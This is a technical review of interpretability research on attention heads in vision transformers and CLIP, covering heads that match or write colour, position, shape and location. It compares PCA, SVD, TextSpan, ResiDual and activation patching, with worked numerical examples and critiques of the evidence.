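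Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) first reported that some heads match patches by colour, in *AttentionViz*, which presents an interactive tool for viewing all of a transformer's heads at once. Earlier tools mostly displayed attention within a single image or sentence. Yeh and colleagues instead plotted a head's queries and keys from many inputs in one shared space, aiming to place each query near the keys it attends to most.

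For this to work, they had to deal with the fact that queries and keys often form two separate clouds. PCA on the raw vectors could then spend its first component on the gap between the clouds, which says nothing about the patches. They closed the gap by adding the same vector $v$ to every key. For a query $q$ and keys $k_1, k_2, \dots$, this changes each score by the same amount:

$$q \cdot (k_j + v) = q \cdot k_j + q \cdot v$$

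The softmax that turns scores into attention weights depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do scores of 7 and 6. Adding the same vector to every key changes all of a query's scores by the same amount, so Yeh and colleagues could move the keys to have the same centre as the queries without changing the attention in any image. Moving the queries instead would change the attention, because adding a vector $u$ to every query adds $u \cdot k_j$ to the scores, which differs from key to key.

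They also multiplied the queries by a constant and divided the keys by it, which leaves every dot product unchanged. This mattered most in the language model GPT-2, where queries and keys had very different lengths.

After these adjustments, distance approximates attention fairly well. Yeh and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the cosine distance and the dot product of queries and keys on photographs from the COCO dataset, where −1 would be a perfect match. It averaged −0.873 over the heads of ViT-32, a model with patches 32 pixels wide, and −0.884 for ViT-16. This is close enough for exploring, but two points can still be neighbours in the plot with little attention between them, especially because a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the 64 dimensions.

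To look for colour heads, Yeh and colleagues gave ViT-32 artificial images containing smooth gradients of colour or brightness. They then browsed the PCA plots of all its heads and picked out one that arranged black-and-white patches by brightness and another that arranged colourful patches by hue. The gradients ran in every orientation, and similar patches clustered wherever they had been in the images, so position does not explain the grouping. The attention maps also showed patches attending most to others of the same colour or brightness.

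Another set of images contained wave patterns with different spacings and angles. One head separated the patches by spatial frequency along one axis of the plot and by angle along the other. In images of concentric circles, patches attended to others with similar curvature, which also suggests that the head matches patches by angle. How orientation selectivity changes with depth is a separate question.

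The evidence for these heads is suggestive but limited. For ViT-32, the tool displays 10 images per head, or 1,000 points, because each image has 49 patches and a class token, each with a query and a key. For ViT-16, it displays only four images. Yeh and colleagues found the heads by eye among 144 candidates and did not test how removing them would affect the model. A gradient through saturated hues also tends to vary in brightness, because yellow is lighter than blue, so the hue head might respond only to brightness. The existence of a separate brightness head makes this less likely, but a test with colours that vary independently in hue and brightness would settle the question.

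The two vision transformers in *AttentionViz* differ in patch size, but both have 12 blocks with 12 heads each, so the tool provides no evidence about whether colour heads recur in larger or smaller models. Queries and keys also do not show what information a head copies after it matches two patches. A head could match patches by hue but copy information about their texture, which is why other researchers apply PCA to the outputs of heads.

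### When a principal component misleads

The choice of probe images affects PCA more than any other choice a researcher makes. If the images vary only in hue, the leading components of any head whose queries and keys retain colour information must reflect hue or something that changes with it. An orderly arrangement by hue would then show only that the head has access to colour, not that it specialises in colour. Yeh and colleagues partly address this problem, because they ran the same images through all 144 heads and only one stood out for hue. But the gradient images don't show how that head treats an ordinary photograph, where differences between objects or positions might dominate its queries and keys.

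PCA also forces its components to be at right angles, and a model has no reason to arrange its features that way. Imagine a head that represents hue along (1, 0) and brightness along a direction 45 degrees away from it. For a crossed set of patches in which both properties vary equally, the covariance matrix is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first component lies at 22.5 degrees, halfway between hue and brightness, and accounts for 85% of the variance. The second is at right angles to the first and matches neither property. A researcher would see one strong component that seems to mix hue with brightness, although the head represents them along two separate directions. With labels, the researcher can recover the hue direction, (1, 0), by subtracting the average cool patch from the average warm patch, because both groups contain the same mixture of bright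 and dim patches. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) applies a related idea to language models, isolating features by contrasting covariances.

Hue causes an extra difficulty because it is circular. If a head placed evenly spaced hues around a circle, the variance would be the same in every direction in the circle's plane, and the first two components would have equal eigenvalues. PCA could then return any pair of perpendicular axes in that plane. Almost identical data might produce a red–green axis in one run and an orange–blue axis in another, so only the plane itself would be meaningful.

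A component can explain much of the variance in a head's queries and keys without affecting its attention. Suppose the keys vary widely along some direction, but every query is zero along it. PCA on the queries and keys together might rank that direction first, even though it adds nothing to any dot product. Conversely, a direction along which the keys vary little can strongly affect attention if the queries are large along it.

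### Splitting the match itself into modes

A more direct approach is to decompose the operation that compares queries with keys. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, do this with singular value decomposition (SVD). If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the normalised tokens of two patches, written as rows, their score before scaling is

$$q_i k_j^\top = x_i W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top$$

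The head's two weight matrices appear only as the product $W_Q W_K^\top$. SVD rewrites this product as $U\Sigma V^\top$, which splits the score into a sum:

$$q_i k_j^\top = \sum_n \sigma_n\,(x_i \cdot u_n)(x_j \cdot v_n)$$

Each term is a mode with a query direction $u_n$, a key direction $v_n$ and a strength $\sigma_n$. In ViT-B the product is a 768 by 768 matrix, but a head has at most 64 modes with nonzero strength because its queries and keys have 64 coordinates.

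For example, suppose that a mode has $\sigma = 3$ and that its $u$ and $v$ both point along a warm–cool direction. If two warm patches have values of 2 and 1.5 in that direction, the mode gives them a score of 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 9. If the second patch is cool, with a value of −1.5, the score is −9. Two cool patches also have a positive score, because the minus signs cancel. The mode therefore makes warm patches attend to warm ones and cool patches to cool ones, much like the hue head in *AttentionViz*. If $v$ pointed the opposite way from $u$, warm patches would attend to cool ones. If $v$ were at right angles to $u$ and represented, say, sharp edges, warm patches would attend to patches with sharp edges, whatever their colour.

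The cosine between $u$ and $v$ is 1 when a mode matches like with like, −1 when it matches opposites, and 0 when it links two unrelated features. PCA on pooled queries and keys finds one set of axes for both, so it has no comparable way to describe a head that links different features.

SVD also needs no images, so the choice of probes cannot distort the modes. However, real tokens may contain little of $u_n$ or $v_n$ even when $\sigma_n$ is large. *SVD-Attention* (2026) raises the question of whether real data use all the modes available to a head. The modes are also subject to a constraint similar to PCA's, because all the query directions in a head must be at right angles to one another, as must all the key directions.

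Pan and colleagues leave out the constant bias terms that some models add to queries and keys, because these terms do not depend on the input. Leaving out the key bias is harmless, for the same reason that Yeh and colleagues could shift all the keys. But a query bias raises the scores of certain keys by the same amount for every query. If a head made all patches attend to bright ones, that preference could come from the query bias, and the head's modes would not show it.

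Pan and colleagues studied 16 models from six families: the original ViT, DeiT (which learns partly from a teacher model), CLIP, DINO, SimMIM and I-JEPA. The last two are self-supervised models that learn by predicting hidden parts of an image. When the researchers displayed the modes on photographs, they could interpret many of them. Some modes linked parts of the same object, while others linked related objects or connected the foreground to the background. These are mostly relations between things in a scene, so the study adds to the evidence that heads have describable roles but doesn't confirm the colour heads in particular.

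The average cosine, weighted by the strength of each mode, was high in early layers and fell in deeper ones. In some models it dropped to zero in the middle layers. Two random directions in 768-dimensional space typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so an average of zero could mean that the modes link unrelated features. It could also mean that modes matching similar features, which have positive cosines, cancel out modes matching opposite features, which have negative cosines.

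A test on the Odd-One-Out dataset supports the general trend. The dataset has 2,001 pictures in which one object differs from a group of similar ones. Pan and colleagues measured how much a patch attended to its own kind of object, to the other kind and to the background. In most models, patches attended mainly to the same kind of object in early layers and more to the surroundings in later layers.

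The trend did not hold in the last few layers of the pretrained SimMIM model, the DINO and DeiT models and the "huge" ViTs, where the cosine rose again. Pan and colleagues suggest that the training objective affects the final layers most, and that filling in hidden patches requires more consistency between similar tokens. Their best evidence is that SimMIM lost the late rise after further training on classification. This explanation does not obviously cover the huge ViTs, so size may also affect how heads match patches in the later layers.

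### Heads that attend to a fixed neighbour

Some heads match patches by position. When Yeh and colleagues coloured the points in their plots by row and column, they found four heads in layers 1 and 2 of ViT-32 that grouped each patch with its left, right, top or bottom neighbour. In layers 3 and 4, similar heads attended along a whole row or column. They also found heads in which each patch attended only to itself. In one of these, head 8 of layer 0, the learned weights for queries and keys had a correlation of 0.94. Because the two projections are nearly the same, each token's query is most similar to its own key.

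Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?*, found the same kinds of heads by clustering the attention patterns of every head in a 12-block, 12-head ViT on 1,000 ImageNet images. Reducing the patterns with PCA first helped little, so they trained a small network to compress them instead, and identified 13 patterns. In layer 1 (the second block, as numbering starts at zero), four heads made each patch attend to the patch on its right, below it, on its left and above it, respectively. Four heads in layer 2 did the same.

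These heads behaved the same way whatever the image contained, whereas heads in higher layers depended on the content and often focused on something like a cat's face. In a head where every patch attends to the one below, patches in the bottom row attend to the class token instead. Li and colleagues report consistent findings in the four pretrained ViTs they examined, which had different numbers of layers and heads.

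In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) carried out the widest search for such heads. They took the attention map of every patch in 5,000 images, shifted each map to centre the attending patch, and averaged the maps for each head. In this average, a head that always attends to the patch itself appears as a dot in the middle. A head that attends to the patch's general surroundings appears as a blob, sometimes stretched along a row or column. If the dot or blob is off-centre, the head attends in a fixed direction. Walmer and colleagues call these offset local attention heads.

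All 20 models examined had offset heads. The models ranged from ViT-S to ViT-H, used patches 8 to 32 pixels wide, and were trained with six methods: supervised classification, CLIP, DINO and MoCo (which both learn by comparing views of an image), and MAE and BEiT (which both predict hidden patches). Some of the larger models also had heads with a diagonal offset. Offset heads usually appeared only in the first three to six layers of the supervised, CLIP, DINO and MoCo models, but the MAE and BEiT models had them in deeper layers too.

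This is strong evidence that the same role recurs. A head that divided its attention evenly over a 14 by 14 grid would give each patch about 0.5%, so a consistent focus on one neighbour is very unlikely to be chance. But the averaged maps do not pair individual heads across models, and the difference between MAE and the supervised models is a reason to expect different depth profiles. No comparable survey covers colour heads.

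Walmer and colleagues suggest that offset heads are necessary. A convolutional filter has separate weights for the pixels to the left and right, so it can easily detect that one feature lies to the left of another. Attention has no built-in equivalent. An offset head can detect which side a feature is on, whereas a head that attends evenly to its surroundings can detect only that two features are close together.

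The argument is plausible, though finding a head in every model shows that training reliably produces it, not that the model needs it. Li and colleagues tested individual heads by setting their attention to zero. Removing head 4 of layer 1, in which each patch attends to the one above, changed that layer's output considerably but hardly affected the final predictions. They attribute the small effect on predictions to head 3 of layer 2, which does a similar job. They removed only one head at a time, so they did not test what would happen if the model lost both. By contrast, removing head 4 of layer 0, in which patches attend to themselves, made the predictions considerably worse.

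### Separating position from content

Sorting heads into those that use position and those that use content is harder when a single head uses both. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) presents a method for this, abbreviated BFD, that combines averages over images with the SVD of Pan and colleagues. For the token at position $p$ in image $x$, it splits the activation $f^{(p)}(x)$ into three parts:

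$$f^{(p)}(x) = \mu_1 + \mu_{\text{pos}}^{(p)} + \mu_{\text{content}}^{(p)}(x)$$

The first part, $\mu_1$, is the average over all images and positions. The positional part is the average at position $p$ over all images, minus $\mu_1$. The content is what remains. For example, if one coordinate of the token is 5 at the top patch and 1 at the bottom patch in the first image, and 3 and −1 in the second, the overall average is 2. The top patch averages 4 and the bottom patch averages 0, so their positional parts are +2 and −2. For both patches, the content is +1 in the first image and −1 in the second.

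"Content" here covers everything that varies between images at a given position, including hue, texture and object identity, so the method cannot distinguish a colour head from one that recognises dogs. The positional part also includes some colour and texture. Photographs tend to have sky at the top, so the average top patch will reflect blueness and smoothness as well as position.

As a check, the study trained linear classifiers to identify a patch's position from its content part, and they did no better than guessing. Subtracting the average at each position gives the content part the same average at every position. If those averages came from the same images as the classifiers' training data, the subtraction alone guarantees that linear classifiers will fail. A nonlinear classifier might still detect position.

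BFD then applies SVD to each head and calculates how much each part contributes to each mode. A mode can link content with content (an eye with the head around it), position with position (the left of the image with the right), or content with position, in which case its response to an object part depends on where the part appears. The study compared a supervised ViT-B/16 with DINOv2's ViT-B/14, using 5,000 ImageNet images. In both models, most of the interaction between queries and keys linked content with content or content with position. DINOv2 had more content-position interaction in every layer and spread its interactions over more modes, while the supervised model relied on a few strong ones.

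The cosines between query and key directions also fell with depth in both models, in line with the findings of Pan and colleagues. In the supervised ViT, many modes in deeper layers had negative cosines and so linked opposites. In DINOv2, the cosines stayed closer to zero.

The study's main text concludes that both heads and the modes inside them specialise in content, position or a mixture of the two. Its appendix makes a more cautious claim about heads and attributes the finer specialisation to individual modes, which can have different functions within one head. A head labelled "a position head" may therefore just be one whose strongest modes concern position.

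The calculation, as the appendix describes it, may also exaggerate how specialised the modes are. It divides a mode's energy (its squared contribution) for each type of interaction by the head's total for that type before comparing the types. Suppose that 99% of a head's energy is content and 1% is position, and that one mode has half of the position energy but only a hundredth of the content energy. The mode's content energy is then 0.99% of the head's total energy, about twice its position energy (0.5%). After the division, the mode scores 50% for position and 1% for content, so it looks like an almost pure position mode.

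The study also applied PCA to the positional parts alone, which gives one point for each place in the grid. In DINOv2, the points formed a nearly flat sheet in all 12 layers, with neighbouring patches next to each other. In the supervised ViT, the sheet had shrunk almost to a line by layer 5. In the deepest layers of both models, however, linear classifiers could identify a patch's exact position about 20% of the time, against roughly 0.5% for guessing. The supervised model had therefore kept information about position that was barely visible in the leading components.

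The study attributes the contrast to self-supervision and connects it with DINOv2's better recognition of whole shapes. But it compares only one model of each kind, and other differences between them could also explain the contrast. The two models have different patch sizes and training data, DINOv2 has four "register" tokens that the supervised ViT lacks, and the smaller DINOv2 models learned from a larger teacher. Both models have 12 blocks with 12 heads each, so the effect of model size on the balance between position and content has not yet been tested with this method.

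## Heads that write colour, shape or place into the image embedding

Researchers study attention heads' outputs to learn what the heads copy between the patches they match. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) used CLIP's shared space for images and captions to describe these outputs in words.

### The embedding as a sum

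Because the residual stream is a running sum, the final class token is its starting value plus everything the heads and MLPs added. CLIP then applies a linear map $P$ that carries the result into the space it shares with text. Leaving out the final normalisation for now, the image embedding is

$$M(I) = P z^0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} P a^{\ell,h} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} P m^{\ell}$$

Here $z^0$ is the initial class token, $a^{\ell,h}$ is what head $h$ in block $\ell$ adds to it, and $m^\ell$ is what that block's MLP adds. Because $P$ is linear, it can act on each term separately, so the head's direct contribution to the embedding is $c^{\ell,h} = P a^{\ell,h}$. This contribution has the same number of dimensions as a caption's embedding, so the dot product of the two measures how far the head pushes the image embedding towards that caption. Each head's contribution is a sum over the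 patches it attends to, so researchers can map where in the picture it came from.

The final layer normalisation complicates this. If $x$ is the summed class token, the layer computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the coordinates of $x$, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. This is not linear, because $\sigma$ depends on $x$. Gandelsman and colleagues run the image through the model, record its $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and treat them as constants. The layer then only rescales each term, and they divide the constant that remains equally among the terms.

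The sum is exact for that image, but each term depends on the others through $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 2 for one photograph and 4 for another because the other heads and MLPs wrote larger vectors, an identical head output contributes half as much to the second embedding. Removing a head's term while holding $\sigma$ fixed also gives a slightly different result from removing the head in a real run, where $\sigma$ would change.

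Gandelsman and colleagues used the sum to find which layers matter most. They replaced the direct contributions of all the MLPs with their averages over ImageNet and measured zero-shot accuracy, where CLIP picks the class whose name best matches the image. Accuracy fell only from 75.25% to 74.12% in OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, by 3.2 points in B/16 and by 1.7 points in H/14. Replacing the contributions of all but the last four attention layers with their averages also made little difference, but doing the same to the last four reduced accuracy drastically.

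These are direct effects only. A head in block 22 works on tokens that earlier heads and MLPs have already changed, so those MLPs may be essential to what it writes. Earlier layers may therefore have computed the colour that a head writes into the embedding.

### Describing a head with sentences

TextSpan, the algorithm that Gandelsman and colleagues introduced, looks for sentences that account for the variation in a head's contributions. It starts with the head's contributions for many images and a pool of 3,498 short image descriptions, most of them about one property. It keeps only the part of each sentence's embedding that lies in the space the head's outputs span. Then it repeats three steps:

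1. Take the dot product of every sentence with every contribution, and pick the sentence whose dot products vary most across the images.
2. Subtract from every contribution the part that lies along the chosen sentence.
3. Subtract the same direction from every remaining sentence.

Suppose a head's contributions to four images, in two dimensions, are (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), and the pool has three sentences: "red" at (1, 0), "strawberries" at (0.8, 0.6) and "outdoors" at (0, 1). The dot products have variances of 4 for "red", 2.92 for "strawberries" and 1 for "outdoors", so TextSpan picks "red". It then subtracts the "red" direction from the contributions and the remaining sentences. The contributions become (0, 1) or (0, −1), "strawberries" shrinks to (0, 0.6), and "outdoors" is unchanged. The variance is now 0.36 for "strawberries" and 1 for "outdoors", so TextSpan picks "outdoors"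 second. "Strawberries" falls behind because most of its original variance came from the "red" direction.

The example also shows that the first sentence in a list of descriptions describes a whole direction, while each later sentence describes only the part of its direction that remains after removing the earlier directions.

Gandelsman and colleagues applied TextSpan to the 64 heads in the last four blocks of ViT-L (blocks 20 to 23, counting from zero). They named five of the heads in the table below. The other three come from the full lists in the preprint, *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023), and have descriptions that are almost all about colour.

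| Block and head | Role | Among the first five descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 21, 0 | Colour | Black and white, sepia, red, charcoal grey |
| 21, 9 | Colour | Blue, purple, pink, orange |
| 22, 10 | Colour | Yellow, orange, cold green, pink |
| 22, 11 | Colour (named) | Charcoal grey, sepia, white backdrop, red |
| 22, 1 | Shape (named) | Semicircular arch, isosceles triangle, oval |
| 23, 10 | Counting (named) | Six subjects, four people, the number 3 |
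| 21, 11 | Geographical location (named) | Arizona, Alberta, Rio de Janeiro, Cyprus |
| 22, 2 | Type of place (named) | Urban park, home interior, subway station |

The last two heads concern where a photograph was taken and are unrelated to heads that attend to a fixed position in the frame. The paper lists the texture head as head 12 of block 23, but its appendix gives the same five descriptions for head 0 of block 22.

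Many heads have no clear role. The descriptions for head 10 of block 20 include a bowl, a bottle, a laptop and an ocean view. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such a head may have no coherent role, that the pool of candidate descriptions may lack the right one, or that the head may make sense only together with others. Splitting the model into smaller parts does not necessarily help. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) pairs single neurons with single heads in a convolutional version of CLIP and still finds pairs that respond to several unrelated things.

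To test whether the sentences capture what matters, Gandelsman and colleagues kept only the part of each late head's contribution that 60 sentences could express, and averaged out the rest. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 75.25% to 72.77%. This is weak evidence for the descriptions, because a ViT-L head has a width of 64, so its contributions can vary in only about 64 directions, and any 60 sentences will cover most of them. It is more informative that image descriptions gave higher accuracy than common English words or random vectors for every number of sentences tested, from 10 to 60. The descriptions therefore fit the heads' main directions better than arbitrary vectors do, although this does not confirm the label of any particular head.

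### Removing the heads that recognise places

If the location labels are right, removing the heads with those labels should make CLIP depend less on backgrounds. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Models tend to mistake land birds over water for waterbirds, and waterbirds over land for land birds. They used the sentences to pick out the location heads by hand, then replaced those heads' direct contributions with averages.

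| ViT-L accuracy on Waterbirds | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 93.1% | 92.1% |
| Waterbird on land | 66.2% | 77.8% |
| Land bird on water | 47.7% | 72.9% |
| Land bird on land | 94.8% | 94.9% |

As expected from the labels, accuracy rose in the two groups where the background is misleading and barely changed in the other two. Removing ten random heads also raised accuracy in the worst group, to 57.7% in the best of five attempts, so choosing heads by label accounts for an estimated 15 points of the roughly 25-point gain. The advantage over removing random heads was smaller in ViT-B and ViT-H, at about 5 and 6 points.

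This is causal evidence for the location heads as a group, but not for the colour heads. For those, Gandelsman and colleagues relied on retrieval, comparing images using only one head's contributions. For a picture of a black-and-white object, the closest matches using a colour head were other images with black-and-white objects.

### Principal components of a head's output

Unlike TextSpan, PCA can find directions that nobody has put into words. In *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) used 80,000 ImageNet images to apply PCA to the outputs of all the heads in five ViT-L models: OpenCLIP, the original CLIP, DINOv2, a supervised ViT and BLIP, which like CLIP is trained on images with text.

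In OpenCLIP, explaining 99% of the variance in a head's outputs took an average of 33 components in the first block and 60 to 62 in the last four. The first component explained 50% of the variance in the first block and about 10% in the last four. In DINOv2, the number of components rose from 12 to 63.

Basile and colleagues describe the heads as low-dimensional, which is true relative to the width of the residual stream, but by this measure the late heads use nearly all of the 64 dimensions available to them. A second estimate, which allows for curved surfaces, was lower, at about 20 dimensions in OpenCLIP's first block, 30 in the middle and 19 in the last. The outputs of a late head may therefore lie near a curved surface that has about 20 dimensions but bends through almost all 64. PCA and TextSpan both use straight directions and would need many of them to approximate such a surface.

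A head's role could still depend mostly on its first component. To test this, Basile and colleagues chose the five sentences that best matched the first component of each late OpenCLIP head and compared them with the five TextSpan chose. Each head's score is how many standard deviations the similarity between the two sets lies above the average similarity between TextSpan's choices and the whole pool of sentences. The letter-reading head, head 8 of block 22, scored 4.93, and both methods chose only sentences about letters. The geographical head in the table scored 2.73.

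The two colour heads in block 21 scored 3.17 and 2.87, while the two in block 22 scored only 0.59 and 0.58. One of the low-scoring heads is head 11, which Gandelsman and colleagues named for colour. Its colour descriptions must come largely from later components, or from several together. That would not be surprising, since hue needs at least two dimensions.

PCA finds directions that fit a head's outputs well, and it works on models that have no text encoder, but the directions need labels afterwards. Text directions already have a meaning, but may fit the head poorly if no sentence in the pool has an embedding in the right direction.

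### What reweighting the components changes

ResiDual, the method that gives the paper its name, tests whether the components matter for classification. It takes a head's contribution $c$, expresses it in terms of the head's principal components, multiplies each by its own weight and converts the result back:

$$c' = \Phi^\top \mathrm{diag}(\lambda)\,\Phi\,(c - \mu)$$

The rows of $\Phi$ are the principal components, $\mu$ is the head's average contribution, and $\lambda$ holds the weights. A weight of 0 deletes a component and a weight of 2 doubles it. The full method also reweights the MLPs' components in this way. Basile and colleagues computed the components on ImageNet, then used labelled images to learn separate weights for each of ten classification datasets, keeping the rest of the model frozen.

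OpenCLIP's average accuracy over the ten datasets rose from 70% to 92%, and BLIP's from 59% to 88%. A trained linear map applied to OpenCLIP's final embedding reached 91%, but it had 590,000 learned values, while ResiDual had 43,000. A smaller version of ResiDual, which left out the MLPs and the weakest components of each head, also reached 91%, with 13,200 values.

Reweighting the principal components of the final embedding reached only 84%, possibly because several heads can write along the same direction when only some of them help with the task. Once the model has added their outputs together, a single weight on that direction scales them all. The gap was largest on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where reweighting each unit separately reached 86% and reweighting the embedding reached 64%.

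In a cruder test on whole heads, Basile and colleagues kept the best-scoring 5% of OpenCLIP's heads for each dataset and set everything else to zero, including the MLPs. Average accuracy was 73%, slightly above the full model's, while a random 5% of heads gave 33%. On handwritten digits, the selected heads reached 85%, against 54% for the full model. Individual heads therefore carry information that the complete sum obscures. But none of the ten datasets involves naming colours, so these results don't test the colour labels.

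### Models without a text encoder

TextSpan needs captions and images in the same space, which rules out DINO, DINOv2 and supervised ViTs. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, get around this by translating each component's contribution into CLIP's space. First, a program traces the model's computation backwards from the embedding and splits it into contributions $c_i$ from heads and MLPs. Then they train one linear map $f_i$ for each contribution, using the loss

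$$1 - \cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\; z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big) + \lambda \sum_i \lVert f_i^\top f_i - I \rVert$$

The first part makes the translated contributions add up to CLIP's embedding $z_{\text{CLIP}}$ of the same image. The second keeps each map close to a rotation. Without it, a map could shrink the direction a head uses most and enlarge a minor one, so a shape head might look like a texture head.

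The translation is rough. Balasubramanian and colleagues checked it on DeiT, a supervised model whose ImageNet classifier provides a direction for each class, so TextSpan can run on it without CLIP. On average, the translated contributions recovered exactly the same name for 18.5% of the ten class names that TextSpan had chosen in DeiT's own space, compared with 8% for a single shared map. Some of the names that didn't match were close.

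Balasubramanian and colleagues score every component for every property rather than giving each component one label. For colour, they take the CLIP embeddings of six phrases, for blue, green, red, yellow, black and white, and measure how closely the component's contribution follows the whole embedding in the space those phrases span. The resulting ranking of components agreed fairly well with a ranking by how well each component matched images to the phrases. For colour, the rank correlation ranged from 0.66 in DINO to 0.87 in MaxViT, a model that mixes convolution with attention. But both rankings use the same translation and the same text embeddings, so an error in either of these could affect both rankings.

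The main finding is that many components in the same model carry the same property. In the larger Swin and MaxViT models, no single component responded strongly to any property, but groups of components did. A search for a single colour head in such a model could therefore fail even if the model represents colour well.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also argue that the specialisation is not a product of the translation. They chose components that scored high for one property and low for the others, then used them to compare images in the model's own space. For a leopard-print handbag, the pattern components returned leopards, and the fabric components returned bags of similar glossy material. The results support the claim because CLIP helped to choose the components but not to find the images. However, there are only a handful of examples, and the researchers adjusted the number of components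 for each image.

Their Waterbirds results are broader. Averaging out ten components that scored high for location but not for birds raised worst-group accuracy in all six models tested, including DINO (80.0% to 91.1%), DeiT (73.3% to 81.5%) and DINOv2 (96.7% to 97.8%). Components that carry background information can evidently form without captions. Without a comparison with random components, it is unclear how much of each gain depends on choosing the right ones. In CLIP, averaging out random components produced a large part of the gain.

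### Heads that produce colour words

In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) moved from image encoders to models that generate text. Their method is closely related to TextSpan, but its dictionary is the model's unembedding matrix, which has one direction for every word or word fragment the model can produce. To find colour heads, they keep only the directions for colour words and rank the heads by how much of the variance in each head's output those directions explain.

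Basile and colleagues tested the ranking of heads on LLaVA-NeXT, which combines an image encoder with a language model, by reversing the sign of the top heads' outputs while the model wrote captions. Reversing 16 heads removed almost all colour words, and a standard measure of caption quality stayed above 80% of its original value. One caption changed from a dachshund in a pink sweater to a dachshund in a sweater. Multiplying the outputs of 32 heads by five increased colour words by more than 60%. The researchers compared both results with those from changing random heads in the same layers.

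This is stronger causal evidence than anything available for CLIP's colour heads, but these heads are in the language model, which receives the image after a vision transformer has processed it. A head that helps produce the word "pink" may have no role in detecting the colour, and removing the word from a caption does not show that the information is gone from the model.

### Whether the word list creates the colour heads

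TextSpan can only return sentences from its pool, so a pool with many sentences about colour might make heads look specialised for colour when they aren't. This worry is reasonable because, after the first results, Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for more sentences about patterns they had noticed, including colours and letters. One of the descriptions of head 10 in block 22, about cold green tones, was also an example in their original prompt.

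All 64 heads were labelled from the same pool of sentences. A surplus of colour sentences could make colour labels more common, but it cannot explain why colour labels fill the lists for four heads while another head gets shapes and another gets numbers. The retrieval test is also useful evidence, because it compares the head's contributions to two images without using any sentences.

In the ResiDual paper, Basile and colleagues compared each head's principal components on ImageNet with its components on other datasets. They paired the most similar components and gave more weight to those with more variance. Head 11 of block 22 stood out as extremely different between ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch, which contains black-and-white drawings of the same kinds of object. A head that responds to colour would be expected to differ in this way, but sketches also lack shading and texture, which could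 also explain the difference. The measurement uses no text, although the researchers picked out this head by eye and then used sentences to interpret it.

A weaker form of the objection still stands, because the head may respond to something related to colour that no sentence in the pool describes well. Gandelsman and colleagues call head 11 a colour head, but Basile and colleagues call it "Grayscale". Its descriptions include sepia, a white backdrop and high-contrast black and white, so it might respond to how saturated a picture is, or to the look of old photographs. Testing it on pictures that differ in saturation but not in hue, brightness or subject would help to decide between these.

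*Head Pursuit* has the same weakness, and it acknowledges that a poor keyword list can lead to the wrong heads. In one experiment on offensive language, however, Basile and colleagues chose heads using some offensive words and then counted others they held back. The held-back words also became less frequent, so the heads affected more than the listed words. A similar test for CLIP would choose heads using sentences about red and blue, then check whether removing those heads affects how well CLIP recognises green and yellow.

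### Patching colour into a grey image

Activation patching tests a colour head more directly. A researcher copies the head's output from a run on a colour photograph into a run on a grey version of the same photograph. If this restores an answer that the model gave for the colour version but not for the grey one, the head's output carried some of the missing colour information.

*Activation Patching in Vision Transformers*, a student project for a course at MIT, illustrates the method on a 12-layer ViT trained to sort small CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. The model often misclassified grey images, for example labelling a deer as a cat. For 1,000 images, the project copied activations from the model's run on the colour version into its run on the grey version, three neighbouring layers at a time, and measured the change in the probability of the correct class. Layer 4 and the final layers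 had the largest average effect, though the effects varied between images.

The result is hard to interpret because it is unclear what the project patched. The project describes its patches as the values of all the tokens after a layer. Replacing all of those would have made everything after the patch match the colour run exactly, so every layer would have restored the answer equally well. The layers differed, so the project probably replaced only the attention outputs. Either way, it patched whole layers, so the result cannot show whether any single head specialises in colour.

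For a late CLIP head, the sum makes a single-head patch easy to calculate. If $e_{\text{grey}}$ is the embedding of the grey image, the patched embedding is

$$e_{\text{patched}} = e_{\text{grey}} + (c_{\text{colour}} - c_{\text{grey}})$$

where the two $c$ terms are the head's contributions in the two runs. (This ignores the change in $\sigma$.) A caption with embedding $t$ then gains $t \cdot (c_{\text{colour}} - c_{\text{grey}})$ in its match with the image. For a picture of a red car, patching a colour head should raise the match with "a red car" more than the match with "a blue car". Repeating the test with a sharp and a blurred copy would show whether the head restores colour in particular, or just whatever is missing.

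*Pruning the Paradox* (2025) points out that TextSpan returns sentences for each head but leaves the researcher to name the concept. The paper introduces a Concept Consistency Score, which measures how well a head's sentences fit one assigned label. A high score makes the label less arbitrary, but it still depends on the sentences available to TextSpan.

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) goes further for heads that read text, which can make CLIP respond to a word written on a picture instead of the object in it. The study ranks heads by several methods, including one that uses no learned features, and measures how well each ranking agrees with the heads' individual causal effects. It also suppresses the selected heads together in ViT-B/16 and ViT-H/14 and records the change in object recognition on held-out images with words added. For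 colour, the same design would measure each head's effect using pairs of colour and grey images, then check whether the heads that TextSpan labels as colour heads rank near the top.

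## Specialised heads compared across model sizes

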